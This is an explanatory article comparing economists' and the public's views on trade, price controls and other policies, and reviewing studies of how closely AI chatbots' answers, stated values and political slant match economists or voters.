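# Whose side AI models take when economists and the public disagree

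## Where economists and the public disagree

Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, learn from large amounts of text and answer people's questions, including questions about economic policy. Most economists hold views on foreign trade, housing supply and price controls (legal limits on what sellers may charge) that much of the public rejects. The companies that build the models therefore have to decide, deliberately or by default, how a model should answer when the two groups disagree.

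"Buy American" rules require the US government to favour domestic goods in its own purchases. About 76% of Americans agreed in a telephone survey that such rules have a significant positive impact on manufacturing employment, compared with 11% of a panel of leading academic economists. Both figures come from *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013), the starting point for later comparisons.

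The expert–public gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of experts and the share of the public who agree with a statement. For Buy American rules, it is 75.65 minus 11.43, or about 64 points. The measure is crude because it leaves out how strongly people hold their views and counts those who are unsure the same as those who disagree.

### How the economists' panel works

The economists' views in the comparison come from a panel that the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has run for about fifteen years, first through its Initiative on Global Markets and now through the Clark Center. The organisers choose senior professors from a handful of elite US departments and try to include Democrats, Republicans and independents, and both older and younger scholars. Members receive a short statement about policy and pick one of five answers from "strongly agree"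 to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or give no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment, and the center publishes every vote under the economist's name. The panel had 41 members at the time of the 2013 study. There are now over 80 economists across an American and a European panel, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page. In 2026 the American members voted on New York's city-owned grocery stores and on federal rules for factory-made homes.

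Forty-one professors are a small sample from which to judge what economists think, and their votes might reflect their politics. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, looked for political influence in the answers to 80 panel questions. Only 6% of individual answers contradicted the prevailing one, and on 32 of the questions nobody contradicted it. They found no liberal and conservative camps, and no tendency for colleagues in the same department to vote alike. The amount of research did predict agreement. The share of "uncertain" answers was about 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none. Gordon and Dahl decided for themselves which literatures counted as large, which weakens the result, but it still gives some reason to read a near-unanimous vote as a summary of research. Here, "expert consensus" means a view held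 by a large majority of the specialists who state an opinion.

The Buy American vote was less clear-cut. The Clark Center's *Buy American* page lists 19 economists who disagreed with the statement, 4 who agreed, and 11 who were uncertain or had no opinion. David Autor of MIT, a leading researcher on trade and jobs, disagreed but wrote that he had seen no rigorous analysis. His colleague Daron Acemoglu agreed and cited Autor's research as the reason. Darrell Duffie of Stanford also agreed, but added that this did not make the rules a good idea. William Nordhaus of Yale was uncertain and commented, "Too confusing."

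A decade later, *The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) provided better evidence. It combined federal purchasing records with a model of trade and estimated that the existing rules on final goods had created up to 100,000 jobs, at a cost of $111,500 to $137,700 per job. Economists could accept those numbers and still vote either way, depending on how they interpret "significant". The Clark Center has at least partly addressed this ambiguity. Since September 2022, its polls have described the size of an effect only as "substantial" or "measurable", and the center defines both terms.

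### The 2013 study

Paola Sapienza of Northwestern University and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago simplified the wording of 19 of the panel's questions and asked them of representative samples of roughly 1,000 US households between December 2011 and December 2012. Zingales was also a member of the panel and a director of the initiative that runs it, and he voted "strongly disagree" on Buy American. The average gap between economists and the public was 35 percentage points. Six of the questions are shortened below, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

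| Statement | Public agreeing (%) | Economists agreeing (%) | Gap (points) | Economists uncertain or without an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fuel tax cuts carbon dioxide more cheaply than efficiency standards for cars | 22.5 | 92.5 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
| The US can stay solvent without cutting Medicare and Medicaid or raising taxes on households below $250,000 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 15.2 |
| Buy American rules significantly raise manufacturing employment | 75.7 | 11.4 | 64.2 | 31.4 |
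| The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) made US citizens better off on average | 46.2 | 94.6 | 48.4 | 5.4 |
| The typical chief executive is paid more than he or she adds to the firm | 66.8 | 39.4 | 27.4 | 51.5 |
| School vouchers would make most public school students better off | 56.3 | 51.4 | 4.9 | 42.9 |

The gap tends to be widest where economists are most certain. Sapienza and Zingales regressed the gap on the share of economists who were uncertain or had no opinion. For every ten points more uncertainty, the gap was about four points smaller. With only 19 questions, the result is weak, significant at the 10% level. It is stronger when the regression accounts for the smaller gaps on the most partisan questions, such as those about President Obama's stimulus package.

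Part of the pattern is arithmetic. The public's agreement fell between 23% and 76% on all 19 questions, so if nearly all economists took one side, the gap had to be more than twenty points, whatever the reason for their consensus. The interesting fact is that the public was so divided on questions where the panel was nearly unanimous.

Economists may disagree with the public because their politics differ. The economists on the panel trusted both government and markets more than the public did, and they leaned more liberal on redistribution and the role of the state. So Sapienza and Zingales repeated the comparison using only the members of the public who most resembled the panel, Democrats with at least moderate trust in markets. The average gap fell only from 35 points to 30, and the gap on Buy American did not fall at all.

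Ignorance doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement, though it is the more obvious explanation. In a separate survey wave, the researchers began three of the questions by telling people that nearly all economic experts agreed with the statement. Agreement that a fuel tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions rose from 23% to 26%, and agreement about NAFTA rose from 46% to 51%. Agreement with the experts on whether anyone can reliably predict stock prices fell from 55% to 43%. People also seem to have known that efficiency standards for cars have a cost, since 70% expected them to raise car prices. They appear to have preferred that to more expensive petrol.

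The remaining possibility is that the two groups were answering different questions. Economists reply publicly under their own names, and may treat each statement as a test of what the research literature says. They also read the statements literally. While 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public gave nearly the same answer to both (46% and 43%), as if people took both to be about whether the stimulus had been worthwhile. Economists are also used to adding up gains and losses across a population, while someone who lost a job to imports may not accept that other people's gains make up for it.

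Sapienza and Zingales favour the explanation that people reject the premises of the economists' argument more than its logic. An economist who calls a carbon tax cheaper than car standards usually assumes that the government will return the revenue. The researchers asked people who preferred car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset the tax by cutting other taxes. Only 17% said they would. Of the rest, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts. Trust in government also predicted support for the carbon tax and for NAFTA among the public, but not among the economists. The economist Bryan Caplan instead attributes the disagreement to systematic errors in voters' beliefs about economics.

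The distrust explanation is convincing for the carbon tax, where the researchers asked people directly for their reasons. It is more of an extrapolation elsewhere. A voter can think Buy American rules create factory jobs without doubting any government promise, and trust in government had no detectable effect on answers to that question. Sapienza and Zingales nonetheless caution generally against using the panel's votes as a policy tool, because panel members answer a narrow question under assumptions that may not hold.

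The questions put to the two groups also differed, as Sapienza and Zingales show by printing them side by side in their online appendix. The public responded to the claim that ending tax deductions on mortgages "would lead to better financing decisions by individuals". The economists' version covered interest on personal borrowing in general, and specified that tax rates would fall to keep both the budget and the burden on each income group unchanged. Some of the 54-point gap on this item may exist only because the economists were given these reassuring conditions in writing and the public was not.

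### What later surveys change

Nordhaus, who had found the Buy American question too confusing, later ran his own comparison. In *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) put simpler questions, in identical wording, to 2,056 members of the public through the polling firm YouGov and to 36 of the 43 economists then on the panel. They scored answers from −1 to +1, where +1 means complete agreement with the expert view and "don't know" counts as zero.

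The gap remained, so mismatched wording cannot fully explain the 2013 figures. Economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04 on whether the long-run gains from free trade far outweigh its harm to jobs. The scores were 0.66 and 0.08 on whether supply and demand, rather than speculators, drive large swings in oil prices. But a public score close to zero does not indicate firm opposition. About a quarter of the public answered "don't know" on an average question, and Nordhaus and Rivers describe the public as more uninformed than wrong.

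They also showed how much an answer can depend on the direction of the statement. Half of the public sample saw each claim in its original form and half saw it reversed. People leaned slightly towards disagreeing both with the statement that a major increase in the minimum wage would reduce employment and with its reverse. The economists' answers also varied with the direction. One half of the panel read that income differences primarily reflect skill and effort, and leaned slightly against the claim (−0.11). The other half read the exact negation, and their answers implied clear support for the original claim (0.44). The two halves had only 18 and 16 members, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

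Nordhaus and Rivers attribute the gap to a lack of knowledge, with interference from ideology, politics and religion. Their method partly assumes this conclusion, because it treats the panel's answers to economic questions as correct. Their statistics support the earlier explanation more than their summary suggests. Formal education was rarely among the best predictors of a person's answers, while trust in some public institution was among the top five for 12 of 15 economic and scientific questions. Trust in the United Nations was the second-best predictor of answers about free trade.

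In a third comparison, for the Economics Observatory, the Britain-based researchers Hans Sievertsen, Johnny Runge and Sarah Smith showed 100 Americans ten statements recently put to a panel of American economists, and found an average gap of 25 points. The gap was 73 points on a ban on "price gouging", meaning excessive prices during a market shock, which the public favoured and the economists did not. It was 54 points on whether dominant companies' market power was a significant cause of inflation, where the public blamed the companies and the economists did not. The economists were just as united on whether securing supplies of semiconductors should be a national priority, but 95% of the public with an opinion agreed with them. *Do Female Experts Face an Authority Gap* (Sievertsen and Smith, 2024), the academic paper from the same project, puts the average gap at 27 points and finds only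 "mixed support" for the idea that the more economists agree with each other, the further they are from the public.

The average gap of 35 points and the 25 points found ten years later aren't directly comparable, because the later study used different statements and a tiny, young sample, and left out everyone who was uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain can greatly change the gap on a single question. In the 2013 data, it raises the gap on school vouchers from 5 points to 28, because most economists either agreed or were uncertain and hardly any disagreed. It shrinks the gap on chief executives' pay from 27 points to 8. In the Economics Observatory figures, it raises the gap on price gouging from 27 points to 73. The average changes much less, from 36 points to 38 across the 17 questions from 2013 that have the necessary figures, so the choice of questions is a likelier reason for the later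 study's lower number.

The finding that people ignore what experts think has also needed some correction. Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, told Americans about the balance of opinion among economists on five issues and found small to moderate shifts, which were larger on technical issues than on symbolic ones. Oddly, people moved further when the researchers attributed the same consensus to a generic sample of people. In their main experiment, Sievertsen and Smith showed each of 3,027 people the view of a single named professor, with a photograph. A one-step change in the professor's answer on the five-step scale moved the respondent's answer by about 0.17 of a step. The effect was stronger for price gouging and absent for corporate power and inflation, so a wide gap between economists and the public does not by itself mean that people won't change their views.

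A more recent comparison, from the 2024 US election, again used identical questions. The Wall Street Journal polled 750 registered voters about the candidates' proposals, and the Clark Center asked 39 panel economists about the same ones. According to the Journal's article, which To Vima republished, 47% of voters approved of tariffs of up to 20% on all imports, while all the economists strongly opposed them. Only 13% of the economists approved of a ban on price gouging for food and groceries, one of the most popular proposals among voters. Such comparisons can hide divisions within the public. EconEdLink's *Voters Love the Policies That Economists Love to Hate* (2024) reports that 68% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats favoured the tariffs.

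The economists also did not consistently expect better results from markets left alone. Among them, 64% supported a $35 cap on insulin prices, as did large majorities of voters in both parties. Support for a $6,000 tax credit for parents of newborns was slightly higher among economists (74%) than among voters (67%), according to Axios' *Harris and Trump economic policies divide voters and economists* (2024).

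### Four ways a model could answer

A model could respond in several ways to the user who asks about Buy American rules. It could defer to economists because they are better placed to judge, and reply that the rules probably do little for manufacturing employment. It could stay neutral on a disputed political question and set out the case for and against the rules. Its makers could instead have it give some weight to public opinion, including the belief of three in four Americans that the rules work. Or the model could separate findings from values, giving estimates of the jobs created and the cost of each one, and leave the user to judge whether the jobs are worth the money.

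## How closely models match economists

When told to answer as economists, most language models agree with the economists' panel at least as often as its own members do. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models 885 of the panel's statements, each with five possible answers, and compared the models' answers with the panel's most common one. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest rate of exact matches, at 65%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 had the lowest, at 45%. Individual economists chose the most common answer 52% of the time.

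Mehmet Gürdal and Orhan Torul, of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, took their statements from polls between November 2011 and January 2026. Most came from the American panel and the rest from the European and finance panels. They tested one older and two more recent models from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Every model received the same prompt, which began "You are an expert academic economist". The models had to choose one of the five answers, give a reason in one or two sentences, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers reduced randomness as far as the settings allowed and left optional reasoning modes off, so most of the models answered without first working through the problem.

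The study's main limitation as evidence about ordinary use is its prompt, which tells the model to answer as an economics professor and choose between "agree" and "disagree". Someone who asks a chatbot whether Buy American rules create jobs doesn't usually do either. The results show that models can reproduce the panel's views on request, but not whether they give those views, obscure them with qualifications or leave them out when a user asks the question in everyday words.

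The measure rewards typical answers, so a model can beat the 52% figure without being a better economist than the people on the panel. A model that has learned what most economists think should beat any one economist who sometimes has an unusual view. Answering "agree" often also helps, because that was the economists' most common answer, at 33% of responses. The models gave it 60% of the time.

Models score much higher if answers one step away from the panel's also count. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scores 97%, the highest of the 15, and even Grok 4.1 reaches 78%. But "uncertain" is one step from both "agree" and "disagree", so a model can score well on this measure without taking a side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" on about a third of the statements, more than any other model, while Grok 4.1 chose it on fewer than 1%.

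The models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 13% for economists. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the stage of training in which companies use human feedback to adjust a model's answers, which may teach it to hedge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models chose "strongly disagree" nearly as often as the economists did (2.7% against 3.1%). Avoiding "strongly agree" lowers the number of exact matches between models and economists, but it wouldn't affect a measure like the expert–public gap, which counts "agree" and "strongly agree" together.

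### Where economists are divided

Models matched the panel less well on recent statements, especially those from 2024 and 2025. This was mainly because economists themselves disagreed about those statements, rather than because the models' training data included too little about recent events. When Gürdal and Torul accounted for how widely the economists' votes were spread and how many were "uncertain", the trend shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically detectable. For every extra ten percentage points of "uncertain" votes, the models' answers were about 0.08 of a step further from the panel's.

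Gürdal and Torul think this happens because models pick up the consensus from text. When economists broadly agree, textbooks and articles repeat the same conclusion and a model can reproduce it, but there is no single conclusion to reproduce on questions that divide economists.

That's plausible, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. If 40% of economists agree with a statement and the rest split between the other answers, even a perfectly well-informed economist will usually give a different answer from the most common one. Economists also match each other less on such questions. Two panel members gave the same answer 47% of the time on the third of statements with the least disagreement, compared with 31% on the third with the most. Disagreement among economists can't be the whole explanation, because the regression leaves most of the variation in the models' errors unexplained.

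Pairs of models, by contrast, gave the same answer 80% of the time on the least disputed statements and 61% on the most disputed. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as often as models from the same company. Someone who asks a second chatbot about rent control is therefore likely to get the same answer, even where two economists would probably disagree.

Models may match the panel partly because they recall its published votes. To test for this, Gürdal and Torul compared answers to statements published just before and just after a model's training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose by about 0.21 of a step at that point, as would be expected if it had relied on text about the older questions. Claude 3 Haiku showed no detectable jump. Both models are old, and the test needs years of polls published after the training data ended, so it provides little evidence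 about newer models.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether economists agree with it. The models' confidence averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Grok 4.1, which matched the panel least often, reported the second-highest confidence at 8.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most on divisive statements.

All 15 models also did worse on statements about what *should* happen than on statements about how things are. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 16 for Grok 3. Gürdal and Torul sorted the statements by keyword, a crude method, and classed only 134 of the 885 as being about what should happen. Still, it makes sense that knowing the research helps less when the answer also depends on values.

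### Which economists the models resemble

Gürdal and Torul tested the models for an economic lean in two ways and got opposite results. They first compared each model's answers with the votes of individual economists. Economists in the United States traditionally distinguish "freshwater" institutions, such as the University of Chicago, from "saltwater" ones, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Freshwater economists tend to expect better results from markets left alone, and saltwater economists from government action to correct them.

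On the same statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to match an economist from Chicago or the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford, than one from Harvard, MIT or Berkeley. Compared with economists from neither group, it was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match the first group and 1.9 points more likely to match the second. For GPT-5.2, the two figures were nearly equal, at 1.8 and 1.9 points.

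Gürdal and Torul report what they call a freshwater bias, which was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 models. Those 13 matched freshwater economists more often than economists in neither the freshwater nor the saltwater group. Only 10 of the 15 matched freshwater economists more often than saltwater economists, and in the five models with detailed figures, that difference was always less than two points.

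Even this small difference may have little to do with ideology. The regression covers all 45,983 responses, including the 18% in which an economist gave no opinion, which a model can't match. Institutions whose members abstain less, or more often vote with the majority, would therefore look closer to every model. Gordon and Dahl also found that colleagues don't tend to vote alike, so an economist's institution is a weak guide to their views.

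The second method scored the wording of each model's reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications for every statement, one for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Another program turned these samples and the models' reasons into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers then measured how similar each model's reason was to each of the five samples. They gave each sample a weight of exp(similarity ÷ 0.01), then divided each weight by the sum of all five to get a probability for each answer.

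Dividing by such a small number magnifies tiny differences in similarity. A sample with a similarity of 0.81 gets 2.7 times as much weight as one with 0.80, and a sample with 0.83 gets about 20 times as much.

This method of scoring the models' reasons puts 22% of the probability on "strongly agree", an answer the models almost never gave. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models have strong convictions that don't show in their votes. It seems at least as likely that the method is noisy, because a two-sentence reason for agreeing with a statement reads much like a reason for strongly agreeing with it. Exact matches with the panel also fell to between 29% and 38% when the researchers used the scores instead of the votes.

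To see whether these scores leaned toward markets or government intervention, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three economists: the market-oriented John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, and the more intervention-oriented Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley. The imitations of Cochrane and Acemoglu differed by at least two steps on 346 statements. On those statements, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. Grok 4.1 was slightly closer to the imitation of Cochrane.

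In their abstract, Gürdal and Torul say the models lean freshwater in their reasoning as well as their votes, but the comparison with the three imitations suggests the opposite. That comparison is open to doubt because it depends on one model's impression of three people. Also, if most of the panel sided with Acemoglu on those 346 statements, a model could end up closer to him just by following the majority.

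### Predicting what studies found

Models can also be tested directly against evidence, rather than against economists' opinions of it in panel votes. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could predict the results of published studies. Each prompt described a study's setting, a cause and an outcome, such as a minimum wage increase and employment. The model had to classify the effect as positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant. As in Gürdal and Torul's study, the prompt gave the model the role of an expert economist.

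The material came from an earlier project, *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, and the researchers kept only the cause-and-outcome pairs that turned up at least twice. Three other models then scored these for quality, and the researchers dropped about a quarter of the findings. Economics professors checked a sample of the remaining findings and approved 87%, so a noticeable minority may contain errors.

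The best models predicted about 84% of the economics results correctly. They did far worse when a study had found no significant effect. On average, the models got only 19% of those right, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. This weakness matters because economists' objection to a popular policy is often that it does very little, and a model that predicts an effect for every policy will tend to miss that.

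Three economists also tried ten questions from each of the project's tasks. They did worse than the models at the basic task of predicting a result from its setting, but better (47% against 36% for the commercial models) when the researchers first showed them a related study with a different result. Three people and ten questions per task are too few to rank economists against models.

For the study of ideology, Lee and colleagues identified disputed findings by asking four models what result a supporter of markets and a supporter of government intervention would each expect. The models weren't shown the actual result, but the prompt included the paper's title, which can sometimes give the result away. The expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of the classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them.

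Of these contested findings, 507 were what a supporter of intervention would expect, 371 were what a supporter of markets would expect, and 178 were neither. The models were right on 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. The gap was 8.5 points for commercial models and 14.2 for the openly downloadable Llama and Qwen models. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the first group than on the second. For the 178 findings that fitted neither side, the published averages imply that commercial models were right only about 21% of the time.

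The gap was largest in healthcare (20 points) and in welfare and redistribution (15 points). It was 1 point in trade, based on only 38 findings. The researchers didn't report separate results for housing or price controls.

The exceptions among the 20 were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better on market-oriented findings, by 3.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points. Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did 12.8 points better on intervention-oriented findings.

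Lee and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It was still 9.5 points when they matched findings by topic and difficulty, though the difficulty ratings came from another language model. It also remained under five changes to the prompt. They then compared versions of two Qwen models from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The gap existed before this training and widened after it, from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one model and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other.

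But a model can produce this kind of gap without any ideology. Of the 878 findings that fitted one side's expectations, 58% fitted the intervention-oriented side's. A forecaster who knew only that proportion, and guessed the intervention-oriented result 58% of the time, would be right on 58% of the intervention-oriented findings and 42% of the market-oriented ones, a gap of more than 15 points. The models guessed in much the same way. When they predicted a result that one side expected, it was the intervention-oriented one 59.5% of the time.

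The models may have learned what the published literature usually finds and defaulted to that when uncertain. Matching the two groups for difficulty doesn't remove this problem, because the same default applies to the matched sample. Users would still get less reliable answers about findings that favour markets, but "ideological bias" is a strong term for this pattern.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

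Gürdal and Torul found a small market-oriented lean in the models' votes, while Lee and colleagues found a larger intervention-oriented lean in the models' predictions. A model could easily show both, because the studies define a lean differently and cover different subjects. For Gürdal and Torul, a model leans towards markets if its answers match economists from Chicago and Hoover slightly more often than those from elsewhere. For Lee and colleagues, it leans towards intervention if it is better at predicting results that a supporter of intervention would expect. The panel's statements cover policy in general, while the contested findings are mostly specific results about workers, patients and firms.

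The studies had five models in common, and each also tested a version of Grok 4.1.

| Model | Same answer as the panel (%) | Within one step of the panel (%) | Extra accuracy on intervention-oriented findings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.6 | 95.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6 | 96.4 | +10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 93.0 | +13.6 |
| Grok 3 | 59.3 | 91.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 96.6 | −0.9 |
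| Grok 4.1 (the "Fast" version in the last column) | 45.2 | 78.0 | +1.6 |

Models that agreed with the panel more often were not necessarily more even-handed about findings. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 matched the economists about equally often, but only GPT-5.2 was much better at predicting intervention-oriented results than other results. Grok 4.1 had a small gap in accuracy between the two kinds of results, but it matched the panel least often.

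The two kinds of lean may also be related. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest tilt towards Chicago and Hoover in its votes and a slight advantage on market-oriented findings. GPT-5.2 had no tilt in its votes and a large advantage on intervention-oriented findings. Grok 4.1 was in between on both measures. With only three models, the matching order could be due to chance.

Both studies tested models available by early 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer ones since. Lee and colleagues found that the advantage on intervention-oriented findings shrank or reversed in some of the latest models they tested, but not in GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models may still have it.

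### Which outcomes models value

A model could agree with economists about a policy's effects and still recommend something different, for example because it gives more weight to jobs than to inflation. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) used a conjoint experiment to measure how models weigh such goals, varying several features of a choice at once to see how much each one matters. In the December 2025 version of the paper, most of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strongly favored high growth, low unemployment and low inequality over low inflation and low public debt. They still gave unemployment and inequality a lot of weight in monetary policy decisions, where one might expect inflation to dominate.

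In the first version, from July, Maxim Chupilkin of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the University of Oxford had instead reported that growth mattered least. The prompts cast the model as a minister or central bank governor, listed a policy's predicted effects on seven outcomes, and asked for a score from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). High unemployment lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 16 points, high inequality by 14 and high inflation by 7, while high growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin repeated one of the five policy scenarios with GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and unemployment had the largest effect in all four.

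The low weight on growth in July may have been due to the numbers in the prompts. The choice was between growth 2 percentage points above the forecast and half a point above it, so even the worse outcome was better than the forecast. For inflation, the choice was between 5% and about 2%. An experiment like this measures how a model reacts to particular amounts, so different amounts could change the order.

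It is also unclear whose side these preferences put the models on. Chupilkin calls them left-leaning, but he did not give the same choices to economists or the public. An economist who accepts every finding about a stimulus package can still care more about unemployment than about debt. The July results contain one small sign of agreement with economists on trade. GPT-4o mini gave a package of lower tariffs and other trade barriers an average score of 64.5, the highest of the five policies, though the other four scored between 58 and 63.

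*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), found a similar dislike of inequality in games where a player divides a sum of money with someone else. Most models favoured equal splits, and their aversion to unequal ones appeared stronger than people usually show in such experiments. But just rewording the prompt to hide the social setting moved the models towards keeping more of the money.

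## How models' answers compare with public opinion

No published study appears to have scored the same models against both economists and the public on the same questions, but two separate findings can be combined to give a rough answer. Models answering in the role of an economist matched the panel of economists best on statements its members agreed on, and the panel tends to be furthest from the public on those statements. A model in that role therefore probably disagrees with the public most where economists most agree with each other. For example, if it gives the panel's most common answer on Buy American rules, it disagrees with three in four Americans.

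Testing a model that has been told to be an economist doesn't reveal much about everyday use, where it has no such role. Without the role, it might give the popular answer or avoid choosing. No study has tested this, but one would be easy to run. Nordhaus and Rivers already have answers from the public and from panel economists to identically worded questions, so a researcher would only need to put those questions to models without assigning a role, in both the original and the reversed wording.

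Most research on models' opinions has asked whether they lean left or right. A left–right score is a poor guide to whether a model sides with economists or the public, because economists disagree with much of the public in both parties, and on some issues they agree with the left.

### A test with tariffs and rent control

Asking a model about both tariffs and rent control could show whether it follows economists or leans left. Most economists oppose both. The American left also mostly opposes broad tariffs, as the 2024 election poll showed, but is much more supportive of rent control. The last two rows of the table are for models' actual answers.

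| Model | Tariffs | Rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Follows economists | Rejects | Rejects |
| Leans left | Rejects | Accepts |
| Leans right | Accepts | Rejects |
| Favours government protection in both markets | Accepts | Accepts |
| GPT-4o mini, in the role of a minister | Mildly favours lower tariffs | No published answer found |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in everyday use | No published answer found | No published answer found |

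The rent-control question is more useful for telling whether a model sides with economists or leans left, since economists and the left agree about tariffs. The tariff question is still necessary, because a model that leans right would reject rent control, as economists do.

The only filled cell in the table comes from Chupilkin's experiment, in which GPT-4o mini mildly supported lower tariffs. That answer is equally consistent with following economists and with leaning left, and we can't tell which explains it without the model's answer on rent control.

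The test's questions will need careful wording. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on changing people's minds, lists as a misconception the belief that limits on rent increases "have a positive impact on the amount and quality of affordable housing". A model could reject that claim about effects and still support rent control because it protects current tenants. The test should therefore ask separately what rent control does and whether a city should adopt it. A model that accepts the economists' findings but still recommends rent control would agree with economists about the evidence and with the left about values.

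### Do chatbots move people towards the experts?

In a March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots side with experts. He had language models pose as users and discuss a range of political subjects with the main chatbots. He concluded that all the chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions and towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances". OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok moved them towards the centre-right. Simulated hardliners on both sides moved towards the middle, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

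The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). The survey records voters' opinions and not economists', which limits what it can show about experts. Moderate opinions can also differ from expert ones. Most economists oppose broad tariffs, for example, so a chatbot that moved a committed free-trader towards the centre would move that person away from the experts.

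A critic writing in UnHerd about a week later attacked the method. By the critic's account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average:

final opinion = 0.8 × user's original opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose opinions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot always answers −2, and the formula moves each user a fifth of the way towards that answer. A user at +10 ends up at 7.6 and a user at −10 ends up at −8.4, so both become more moderate. A user at 0 moves slightly left, to −0.4. Burn-Murdoch reported this pattern for the centre-left chatbots, and the formula produces it for any chatbot with a mild opinion, whether or not real people would change their minds.

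The 20% weight is also hard to justify. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study of persuasion in the journal *Science*, but UnHerd's critic points out that the models in that study were told to persuade people, and that the study doesn't support a general shift of 20%. The complaint that he ignored sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, is less fair, because he tested chatbots that knew the user's leanings. The part of his analysis that holds up is about the chatbots' own answers, which were mostly moderate, with Grok to the right of the others, and stayed that way for simulated users of different political views.

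### How neutral is ChatGPT's model?

Other researchers have studied what models write, and they disagree most sharply about OpenAI's models. Schaul (2026) put 30 political questions to six models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and government-funded health insurance for everyone. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers, even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings.

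The questions came from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), in which more than 10,000 Americans compared answers from 24 models in pairs. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans about this. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), written for Stanford, reported that the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

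Perceived slant is a reasonable measure when a question depends on values, as most of these did. It is riskier on economic policy, where people might see slant in a model's answer because it reports a well-supported finding that one party dislikes. Andrew Hall, one of the three researchers, told Harrison that people might see bias even in a model that announced it would stick to facts.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, found OpenAI's model to be the most neutral of six tested before Sweden's September election. The study combined each of 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro or introducing a wealth tax, with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post. Prompts were either neutral or asked for text in favour of or against the proposal, and the models produced about 148,000 texts in total. Given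 neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced or purely descriptive texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

The table compares the two tests' results for the companies that appear in both. The Post's percentages are from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Company | Washington Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments (%) | Sweden: proposals with mostly neutral texts (out of 107) |
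|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80 (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) |
| DeepSeek | 70 (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 43 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| xAI | 40 (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) |
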